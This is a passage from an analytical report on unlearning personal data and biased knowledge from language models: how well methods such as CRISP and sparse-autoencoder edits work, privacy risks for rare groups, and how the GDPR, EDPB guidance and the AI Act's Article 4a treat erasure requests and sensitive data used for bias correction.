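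| Study | To be forgotten | Model | Target, before | Target, after | Other, before | Other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | Hazardous biology | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.3 | 30.9 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| CRISP | Hazardous biology | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 55.3 | 29.7 | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| CRISP | Cyberattacks | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.0 | 29.4 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| CRISP | Cyberattacks | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 33.9 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
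| Yamashita | 100 famous people | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.1 | 46.8 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| Yamashita | 100 famous people | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 80.1 | 57.1 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Models edited with CRISP score close to 25% on its four-option questions, about what guessing would achieve. They also kept more related knowledge than models edited with rival methods in every setting except cyberattacks with Llama. On the harmless biology questions, Llama scored 74.1% after CRISP and 67.8% after a method that pushes activations in a random direction. However, CRISP made the model's writing about biology less fluent, lowering its fluency score from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2.

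The results for people are much weaker than they first appear. The answers in that test are names, dates and other facts that a model can rarely guess, so a score near zero would show forgetting. The edited models still answered about half of the questions correctly, although this was better than any rival method's result. With prompts designed to get around the edit, the edited Llama model answered 56.3% of questions correctly.

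Yamashita and colleagues also translated the model's internal activation at the end of a person's name into the 50 words it most strongly suggested, and counted how many came from texts about that person. Gradient ascent hardly changed the count, even after enough training to suppress the person's facts in the outputs. Their own method reduced it substantially in the middle and later layers. This is decent evidence that their method changes more than the outputs, but the test covers only the words the model associates with the name, not what information remains in its parameters.

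That limit matters for the newsletter editor. The edit trains the model to treat a name as unfamiliar, but the model may still produce the address when prompted with the newsletter's opening lines, even if they don't mention the name. The test would have to include such prompts, as well as private individuals, since every person in the benchmark was famous.

It is doubtful that either edit counts as removal. Ren and colleagues class edits that use sparse autoencoders as suppression, and argue that LoRA can't erase knowledge because it leaves the original parameters frozen. LoRA's failure in Kowalczuk and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, although they tested a different kind of model. Ashuach and colleagues say that information may remain in the model after CRISP, and that whether CRISP can resist deliberate attempts at extraction is an open question. Nobody seems to have given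 either method a test as demanding as the one NeMo failed.

### Does a larger dictionary help?

An edit based on features can be only as precise as the features. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, varied the size of the dictionary, the number of features an autoencoder can learn, from about 4,000 to 64,000. They fine-tuned four small language models on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and then tried to make each model forget one author at a time. For each author, they found the features that responded more strongly to that author than to the others and turned them down while the model ran. They measured

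selectivity = rise in error on the target author / rise in error on the other authors

A selectivity of 1 means that the edit harmed both equally. The averages were:

| Model | Parameters | Smallest dictionary | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 3.08 | 6.06 |

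A larger dictionary greatly helped the two larger models but did not help the smallest. In GPT-2 Large, it also better separated the target author from the others. Among the 2,048 features that best distinguished the target author, the share active for both the target and the others fell from 0.90 to 0.47. The choice of layer mattered too, but no layer was consistently best.

Selectivity is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much the model forgot. It is 6 whether error rises by 0.06 on the target author and 0.01 on the others, or by 0.6 and 0.1. Even at 6, error on the other authors rises a sixth as much as error on the target. The study also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting such edits as certified deletion. The study therefore suggests that bigger dictionaries make suppression more precise, but it doesn't test removal.

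### Forgetting in one language

Unlearning information in one language may leave it accessible in others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) taught models information in one language, unlearned it in that language, and tested 173 others. Unlearning blocked fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to the information as fully as the original one. Testing for the editor's address only in English would miss all the routes through other languages.

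Stereotypes may be easier to unlearn across languages than isolated facts, perhaps because a stereotype that appears in many languages shares more of its internal representation across them. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that unlearning stereotypes in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in every other language tested. But the two studies used different data and methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

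### Who bears the failures

An average score can hide that unlearning fails more often for some people than for others. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using phone numbers in the Enron emails. The Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times in the archive and the Allentown code 484 appears once, so a test that picks emails at random will almost never include 484.

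The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and unlearned 1% of them. They then repeated the experiment after changing only the area codes in those emails to 484. To measure what remained, they used attacks that guess whether a given email was in the training data. An attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random unlearned email above a random email the model never saw, so 0.5 is chance. The leakage score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

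leakage = (AUC for unlearned model − AUC for retrained model) / AUC for retrained model

If the two AUCs are 0.65 and 0.50, the leakage is 0.30. A negative score means the model has forgotten too much, which also reveals that someone requested a deletion.

In one attack on GPT-2, leakage before any unlearning was 0.300 for the ordinary emails and 0.447 for those with the rare code. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered these scores to 0.151 and 0.242, which left the emails with the rare code about 60% more exposed than the ordinary ones. Across several unlearning methods, two models and three kinds of data, the excess was at least 20% in most cases. In one of the exceptions, gradient ascent on Llama 2 overshot so badly that the score for the ordinary emails ended up further from zero.

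"Minority" here means a rare area code, email domain or year of a court judgment, not an ethnic or religious group. The result would carry over to people whose names, addresses or circumstances are rare in the training data. That seems plausible for many ethnic or religious minorities, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Developers can also try to prevent memorisation during training, for example with differential privacy. It uses the same kind of inequality as approximate unlearning, but compares models trained with and without any one training example. The usual method limits the length of each example's gradient (the change the example would make to the parameters), then adds random noise. If the limit is 1, an example with a gradient of length 4 loses three quarters of its influence.

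Unusual examples tend to have long gradients because the model predicts them badly. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) explains that shortening these gradients can suppress what a model learns about under-represented groups, so accuracy falls most for those groups. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius (2025) found that careful tuning doesn't reliably solve this, and that a method can perform unequally across groups on one measure but not on another.

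Private training can still narrow the gap in exposure between groups. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much better than chance an attacker could tell whether an example was in the training data. The most and least exposed groups differed by 4.92 percentage points with ordinary training and 3.54 with private training. Two older auditing methods suggested that private training slightly widened the gap in the same model, so the result depends on the auditing method. The groups were the ten digits in a collection of handwritten numbers, so the experiment tests the method but provides hardly any evidence about people.

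Yang and colleagues also found that groups with longer gradients were more exposed, because long gradients make their data easier to detect. Long gradients also make these groups lose more accuracy when a developer protects their data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that training that emphasises under-represented groups to improve fairness can make a model memorise their data more strongly. Leaving a vulnerable group out of the training data shifts the risk to another group.

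*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tests whether training that limits memorisation also reduces stereotypes. It uses VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters and the only public language model whose initial training used differential privacy. VaultGemma's ε is 2, so one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, leaving δ aside. On a test with pairs of sentences, an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. VaultGemma preferred it 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.0% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 64.3% for a larger one.

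The advantage did not carry over consistently to the text the models wrote. VaultGemma had the smallest gap between how respectfully it described men and women on one measure, but its gap on another set of prompts was larger than either ordinary model's. In tests that asked for decisions about income, reoffending or credit, all three models often did little better than chance, so their fairness scores meant little.

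Tenorio and colleagues suggest that differential privacy weakens memorised links between groups and traits. A simpler explanation is that VaultGemma is a slightly weaker language model. On another test, it ranked a relevant sentence above an irrelevant one 86.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% and 90.3% for the other models. The models that scored higher on this test also showed a stronger preference for stereotypes. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training example, but a stereotype about nurses comes from millions of examples, so there is little reason to expect differential privacy to remove it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same model on the same data with and without differential privacy, and compare versions that predict ordinary text equally well.

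## When a model holds personal data, and what a request for erasure can require

Suppose the newsletter editor asks a developer to delete the email address. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to erasure, but only of personal data, so the editor's rights depend on what counts as personal data. The address clearly counts when it is in the training set or an output, but whether the model's parameters count is disputed. If they do, the GDPR applies even to an unused copy of the model on a server, and the editor can ask the developer to change the model itself. If they don't, the developer can delete the newsletter from its files, stop the address from appearing in outputs and leave the model as it is.

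### The argument that models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information defends the second view in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). A language model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Its parameters reflect that "ller" often follows "Mü", and that in other contexts "he" does, which gives "Mühe", the German word for effort. According to the Commissioner, these are patterns of language and contain no information about a woman called Mia Müller. On this argument, a token points to nobody, unlike the IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person's device or car.

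Under the Court's case law, a person is identifiable only if somebody could identify them by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost or labour. The Commissioner also doubts that extraction attacks meet this condition, because they take expertise, the attacker needs the training data to tell memorised text from invented text, and getting round a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. In one research project, the prompts for an attack cost only $200, but the Commissioner replies that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they checked the results against.

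The argument that a model holds no personal data because single tokens contain none is weak. Single letters contain no information about anyone either, but a medical file does, because the information lies in how the letters are arranged. Wei and colleagues' experiment is a direct counterexample. A model learned to supply invented birthdays that nobody could guess, so its parameters must have held them.

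Pasting the opening lines of an old newsletter into a chatbot takes no expertise, and the editor can recognise their own address in the reply without seeing the training set. Many published attacks do take expertise, so the argument from effort is better, but it doesn't cover this case.

Other German regulators have taken a different view. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the state's regulator thinks a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data. The federal regulator, BfDI (2025), pointed out that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The law firm VISCHER proposed a compromise in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), judging the question from the position of the people who write the prompts and can see the answers.

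### The European test: how likely is extraction?

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent enforcement among Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not always do so.

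Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. With other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original text but still allows someone to recover it. The EDPB therefore wants regulators to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person whose data went into training:

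- someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. Which means are likely depends on the cost, the time needed, the technology available, what other information an attacker might have, and who can reach the model. An unknown number of people may try unknown methods on a public model, while an internal one may be open only to a company's employees.

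The test applies to every person, so a low average rate of leakage doesn't satisfy it. When Luo and colleagues gave models a person's name, the models recovered at most 0.06% of email addresses. At that rate, a model trained on the Pile, which has an estimated 12.6 million addresses, would reveal about 7,600 of them. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a developer can't know in advance how much testing is enough.

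The developer has to document its case, because a regulator that cannot confirm the protective measures worked may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. In image generators, for example, the edit made with Wanda passed every test with the original prompts but failed with altered ones.

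The two views have different consequences:

| Question | Hamburg Commissioner | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover storing a model? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Can someone ask for erasure from the parameters? | No | In principle, if the model holds their data |
| Can unlawful training make later use of the model unlawful? | No | Possibly, if the model still holds personal data |
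| Does the GDPR cover personal data in outputs? | Yes | Yes |

The EDPB's view has more weight, because national regulators must take the utmost account of it. When the Hamburg paper appeared, the Court of Justice had not ruled on whether language models store personal data. The EDPB's view also fits the technical evidence better. Some models plainly retain details about some people, and a single answer for all models would be wrong.

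### What changed in 2026

The EDPB adopted two relevant drafts for public consultation on 7 July 2026. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this "relative" approach to a Court of Justice case, *EDPS v SRB*.

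For AI, this could mean that the same model is personal data for one company and anonymous for another. The developer has the parameters and perhaps the training set, so it can search them for the editor's data. A shop that rents access to the model to answer customers' questions can search neither. This is close to the compromise the law firm suggested two years earlier.

The other draft is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which covers the use of software to collect material from websites. The EDPB says that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It therefore suggests that developers take care before training by filtering out recognisable identifiers such as phone numbers, removing duplicates and letting people opt out before collection begins.

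Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the admission but criticises the EDPB for not always adjusting its requirements to match. That criticism doesn't apply to every part of the draft. For special category data that appears in outputs, the EDPB asks for output filters immediately and unlearning only in the longer term, which is roughly what the technology allows.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, originally included a change to the definition of personal data. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, analysed the package in October 2026. Lawgent, which published his paper, summarises it in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). According to this summary, Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the change but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He thinks the change would fundamentally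 undermine data protection in the EU, and that other proposals under discussion would weaken the rights to information and objection.

In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy activist Max Schrems warned that the Omnibus would allow a data "land grab", in which AI companies could use anything people have ever entered into a digital system. The European AI Forum (2026), an industry group, called the Omnibus a meaningful step towards more coherent and risk-based rules, and complained that legal uncertainty is holding back AI development. The editor can rely on the existing definition unless legislators change it.

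### Does finding a person's feature settle the question?

Interpretability research might give the editor a new argument. It is an inference from the EDPB's test, and the EDPB has not made it in this form:

1. A model isn't anonymous if someone can obtain information about a person in its training data by means they are reasonably likely to use.
2. Those means include deducing the information from the model itself, with little or no prompting, and they grow as technology improves.
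3. A developer that can find a feature for a person has such a means.
4. That developer can therefore no longer say that its model holds nothing about the person.

The EDPB's Opinion supports the first two steps. Research cited in the Hamburg paper lends some support to the third. The Hamburg Commissioner cites an Anthropic experiment, in which a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a chatbot talk about nothing else, to show that nobody can adjust a model's parameters selectively without risking its overall functioning. The research behind that experiment, by Templeton and colleagues, also found features for individuals such as Albert Einstein. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, but such features are hard to reconcile with the claim that training leaves only general patterns and no reference to individuals.

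The third step still needs more evidence. A feature that responds to "Mia Müller" may show only that the prompt contains her name, since Heap and colleagues found readable features even in random networks. The feature's label may also be wrong, as it was for the coffee feature that responded to "coffin".

Evidence that the feature leads to facts about the person would be much stronger. Yona and colleagues came close to showing this when they removed the name from a question and could often still get the right answer by activating that name's neuron. If a developer got such a result for a living person, with facts that nobody could guess, it would have trouble claiming that its model held nothing about them.

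A feature for a person supports the claim that a model holds their personal data only if the developer can use the feature to recover information about them. Showing that it responds to their name is not enough. A search that finds no such feature is poor evidence that the model no longer holds their data, because autoencoders miss most rare concepts.

This argument may give developers a reason not to search their models for personal data. The EDPB's test reduces this problem because it also covers what other people could do to find the data, and the developer has to make the case that the model is anonymous. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's help, but a regulator might have to ask the developer of a closed model to search it.

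The editor hardly needs the argument. If the model produces the address when given the newsletter's opening lines, that is simpler evidence than any feature, and a regulator can check it quickly.

### Erasure, rectification and objection

Shrishak, in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report for the EDPB, lists the rights that the GDPR gives to individuals. Three matter most here, and each has limits in the text of the law:

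| Right | What a person can ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example if the data is no longer necessary, the processing was unlawful or an objection succeeded | Freedom of expression and information, legal duties, public health, research and archives, legal claims |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | The data must be inaccurate or incomplete |
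| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on legitimate interests | Compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or legal claims |

The right to object depends on the developer's legal basis for using the data. Companies that scrape the web can rarely get everyone's consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". The interest must be lawful and specific, the developer must really need the personal data to pursue it, and the developer must judge that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Anyone can then object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer must stop using the data unless it can show overriding reasons.

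The editor has a good case for erasure, because an AI company has no obvious need for one private person's email address and the public has little interest in it. A minister who asked for a corruption conviction to be erased from a model would probably lose, because freedom of information weighs heavily against the request.

Even without a request from an individual, a regulator that finds a developer trained a model unlawfully can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the training set. The EDPB says that where partial erasure isn't possible, a regulator may order the deletion of the whole data set, the model or both, if the order is proportionate. The regulator can consider the risk to individuals, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and whether a remedy such as retraining is feasible. Deleting a model might be proportionate if it was built mainly from stolen medical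 records, but one leaked address is unlikely to justify deleting a large model.

### The editor's request, step by step

To carry out the request in full, the developer has to identify the editor, find the address, remove it and prove that it is gone.

A developer may hold billions of documents without being able to identify the people in them. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect extra information just to handle their requests. The EDPB explains in the scraping guidelines that such a developer can decline requests for access, rectification and erasure until the person supplies details that identify them. This exemption doesn't cover the right to object.

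The editor should therefore send the address, the newsletter and, if possible, the prompt that produces the address. In its 2024 Opinion, the EDPB suggests that developers accept reports of memorised data in this form, so that they can reproduce the problem and test unlearning methods. Concept detection helps little at this step, because a feature for the editor's name might respond to anyone with that name.

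A text search will find the address in the training files. To locate it inside the model, the developer could train a probe on text about the editor, or trace the leak to the components that cause it.

The earlier experiments give little reason to expect a clean result. A general-purpose autoencoder is very unlikely to have a feature for the editor, and Lee and colleagues' tests suggest that even a feature responding to the address may have no special role in producing it.

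Deleting the newsletter from the training files keeps it out of future models, as long as the developer doesn't scrape it again, but doesn't change the existing model. Retraining that model from scratch to remove a single address seems disproportionate. The developer could more reasonably collect requests and honour them all the next time it trains a model, but the editor might wait a long time.

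Unlearning is much faster than retraining the model. Detection could show which parameters to change, as CRISP does for whole topics. But edits that seem to remove a memorised item may only suppress it, and no published method has reliably removed a private person's data from a large model.

A probe could provide evidence of erasure that prompts cannot, if it could tell the editor's address from similar ones before the model was edited but not afterwards. This wouldn't prove that the address was gone, because information can remain in a form that a simple probe misses.

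A sensible regulator would ask for several kinds of test. The developer could try to recover the address using the newsletter's opening lines, rewordings, other languages and a little further training, and compare the results with those for an address the model never saw. These tests can't show that recovery is impossible, but the EDPB asks only that its likelihood be insignificant. Awkwardly, the developer has to keep a copy of the address to test for it.

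### Output filters

A filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks anything on a list. It may be the most useful immediate remedy for the editor, because it takes effect within hours and, unlike removal, also blocks personal details the model guesses correctly.

Whether a filter satisfies the law depends on whether the parameters count as personal data. The Hamburg view is that the GDPR covers only the inputs and outputs of a working system, so a good filter could be enough. The EDPB's view is that filters reduce the chance of obtaining data through prompts but may not stop someone with direct access to the model. A filter that suppresses the address has not erased it if the parameters still hold it.

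In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB accepts filters as a stopgap. If special category data appears in an output, the developer should act at once, for example by strengthening its filters or restricting certain prompts. If unlearning can one day guarantee deletion, it may become an alternative to filters or retraining. That passage doesn't cover ordinary email addresses, but it would be odd to demand more for an email address than for health records.

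Filters have practical faults too. The developer has to store the address to block it. It could instead store a hash, which is a code computed from the address, but that would match only the exact string, and the model could still write "jane at example dot org". Blocking the editor's name would also stop the model from naming anyone else who shares it.

### Copies that other people have downloaded

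The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't change or delete the copies people already have. Users can also run those copies without a filter.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other organisations using the data of the request. A developer could meet these duties by publishing a notice and a new version of the model, but would struggle to do more if it didn't know who had downloaded the old one.

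The editor could also write to a company that runs an old copy. According to the EDPB, a company that deploys a model containing personal data has its own responsibilities, including checking appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully. But the editor would have to find every such company, and the GDPR doesn't apply to someone who runs the model for purely personal purposes. So for open-weight models, a filter or an edit after release gives much weaker protection than removing the address before training.

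### When the statement is false

Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* describes how ChatGPT falsely told a user that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The answer gave the man's full name and mixed the false claims with details that resembled his real life. In March 2025 the privacy group NOYB complained to Norway's regulator that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had breached the GDPR's principle of accuracy. Ireland's regulator is now handling the case.

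Because the model invented the crime, there may be nothing to erase from the parameters. Jansen raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and answers that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story and happens to choose a real person's name, a reader would presumably take the result as fiction. The statement about the Norwegian man seems much more likely to be taken as fact.

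The EDPB's documents support treating that answer as personal data. The EDPB wrote in 2024 that people may extract inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from a model, because the model infers it statistically. In the scraping guidelines, the EDPB adds that if a developer expects its model to produce personal data, the output should comply with the principle of accuracy. Even the Hamburg Commissioner agrees that people can ask for access, rectification and, where it applies, erasure when a chatbot gives false information about them, but limits these rights to the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

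The company can correct or delete a stored conversation, but the model writes a new answer each time, so the next user may get the same accusation or a different one. In practice, the company could block certain statements about the man or give the model a correct account of him to use whenever his name comes up.

Concept detection might offer a more direct remedy. Yamashita and colleagues' method trains a model to treat one person's name as unfamiliar, which might stop it from generating false claims about the man's past. However, they tested whether models stopped producing true facts about famous people, and a private person's name may already be unfamiliar to the model.

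### What developers do on request

The clearest evidence of current practice comes from Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) dealt with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X over about 180 AI products and services. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations, and the regulator reports significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children.

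Removing people's data from trained models isn't among the improvements the Data Protection Commission names. Its full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure.

Most of the known measures concern what goes into training. Meta made its forms for objecting to the use of personal data easier to use after recommendations from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), according to Law Society Gazette's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training*. X agreed to stop using EU users' data to train its Grok model and to delete the data sets it had built, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Deleting a data set doesn't alter a model that has already been trained on it. In 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's training of generative AI despite this agreement, according to the regulator's *Annual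 Report 2025* (2026).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now expects more cases about AI agents, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Agents can read a user's email, including messages from people who never agreed to this. The DPC says in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages but have now promised not to. That promise probably protects people more than any later right to erasure, because a model can't memorise a message that never enters its training data.

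According to the same statement, people have a right to opt out of AI training, which someone with a Meta account can do by filling in a form. The newsletter editor may have no account with the developer and may not know that it copied the newsletter, which somebody else may have put online years ago. The EDPB accepts that a developer scraping old material on a very large scale may not have to inform people individually, and that a public notice can be enough. It also suggests an opt-out list on which people could name the websites that contain their data. Such a list would help the editor only with models that developers have not yet trained.

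## Whether the law lets developers use sensitive traits to find and correct bias

Finding a bias can require developers to hold more information about people, which data protection law mostly discourages. A probe for race needs examples labelled by race, and EU law bans the use of such labels for real people unless an exception applies. Since the summer of 2026, EU law has had a broad exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception covers only the use of the data, so whether a developer may then steer a model by race or sex depends on equality law.

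### Which data the law protects

Special category data is personal data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the list consists of:

- racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade-union membership;
- genetic data, and biometric data that serves to identify a particular person;
- data on health, sex life or sexual orientation.

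Article 9 of the GDPR does not list sex or age among its special categories of data. A developer who labels photographs of real people as men or women therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as legitimate interests. Labelling them by race also requires an Article 9 exception, and the EDPB confirms that both are needed for scraped data. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that people have clearly made public themselves, healthcare, scientific research and a "substantial public interest" laid down in law.

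In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB is somewhat more lenient about sensitive data that a developer collects by accident. It draws on *GC and Others*, a Court of Justice ruling about a search engine, and asks for measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that the EDPB separates this "residual" processing from intentional processing, which always needs an Article 9 exception. Someone who sorts scraped biographies by religion to train a probe is processing sensitive data intentionally, so this leniency would not apply.

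### Guesses, invented people and internal features

A label can count as special category data even if a classifier guessed it. The Court of Justice reads the word "revealing" in Article 9 broadly, and an article on Mondaq warns advertisers that their targeting may trigger Article 9 even when users never stated the trait. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that Article 9's ban applies whether or not the information is correct. A classifier that wrongly guesses that a real patient is Black has probably still produced special category data. A guess about a face that an image generator invented is not special category data, because it isn't about a real person.

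Synthetic examples are the safest kind, because a note about an invented patient is not personal data unless the model that wrote it copied a real patient's details. A real hospital note with the stated race changed is still personal data if somebody could identify the patient, because it describes that patient's illness and history. Health data is a special category whether or not the note mentions race.

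An internal feature is harder to classify. Its direction describes the model rather than any particular patient. But the score that a race feature like Ahsan and Wallace's gives to one patient's note amounts to a weak guess about that patient's race. If a researcher saves the score next to the patient's number, it looks like any other guessed label.

If the model computes the score and then discards it, the score arguably reveals nothing. The opposite reading would be hard to limit and could cover surnames too, since they also hint at ethnic origin. No court seems to have ruled on activations. A careful developer would treat stored activations from real notes as sensitive data, because they could preserve much of the same information after the notes are deleted.

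### The exception and its six conditions

The exception for bias work used to be in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It applied only to providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and only to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a wider Article 4a. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* sets out, the use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions. The right-hand column gives one way each condition would probably affect a search for a race feature.

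| Condition | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Try invented texts first |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and keep the labels out of other projects |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls and duties of confidentiality | Let only named researchers open the labels |
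| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Run the model in-house |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Keep no permanent collection of labelled people |
| (f) Written reasons why the use was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Save the results of the synthetic test |

Under condition (a), the case for using real data weakens as synthetic tests improve. There is some evidence that synthetic tests still fall short. When Ahsan and Wallace ablated race features, the share of Black patients among invented cases fell sharply, but the racial gap on real notes barely changed. A developer who had tested only invented patients would have thought that the edit worked.

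Condition (d) is unclear about contractors. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from contractors who process data on a company's instructions, but Article 4a refers only to "other parties", which, read strictly, could rule out even contractors. Condition (e) doesn't specify whether a developer can keep a direction learned from the labels. The developer probably could if the direction is an average over thousands of people, because it then describes none of them individually.

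The new article extends the exception to deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and to providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. For these groups, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The developer of an image generator could rely on the exception, but would have to show that skewed pictures harm fundamental rights, which is harder to argue than it is for a refused loan.

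This extension does not require anyone to look for bias, but the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require providers to examine their training data for harmful biases. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Support and criticism

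The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI. Its draft would have allowed the use of sensitive data where "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary". *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported the wider exception in principle. The two bodies argued that undetected bias may expose everyone a system later assesses to wider risks, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they asked legislators to restore the "strictly necessary" test, limit the exception to sufficiently serious bias and give examples.

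Legislators accepted much of this. The political agreement of May 2026 restored the requirement of strict necessity, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The preamble now gives a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences as an example of a system outside the high-risk category. The threshold for how serious a bias must be is still loose, since "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could describe many biases. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

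Douwe Korff, the law professor whose paper Lawgent published, objects that the exceptions in Article 10 weaken the rules on sensitive data where people need them most. The summary of his paper mentions only Article 10, but the objection is stronger against Article 4a because that article lets far more organisations hold such data. If a list of patients sorted by religion leaked, it could harm the minorities the exception is supposed to help.

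The supporters have the better case where a system influences jobs, loans or medical treatment, because measuring a racial gap in real decisions requires some information about race. Their case is weaker for ordinary products, where the likely harm is smaller and regulators may never check whether a company met the six conditions. The rule also doesn't require companies to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know can leave its model untested if it falls outside the high-risk category.

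Official guidance is still sparse. The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that these will cover bias detection. The other Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is not yet law. *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German site netzpolitik.org's news page, reports that member states agreed their position on it in October 2026.

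### When a correction is itself unequal treatment

Article 4a lets an organisation use sensitive data to correct a bias, but it does not specify which corrections equality law allows. EU and US law both distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Treating someone worse because of race or sex is called direct discrimination in the EU and disparate treatment in the US. A neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage is called indirect discrimination in the EU and disparate impact in the US, and an organisation can defend it with a good enough reason.

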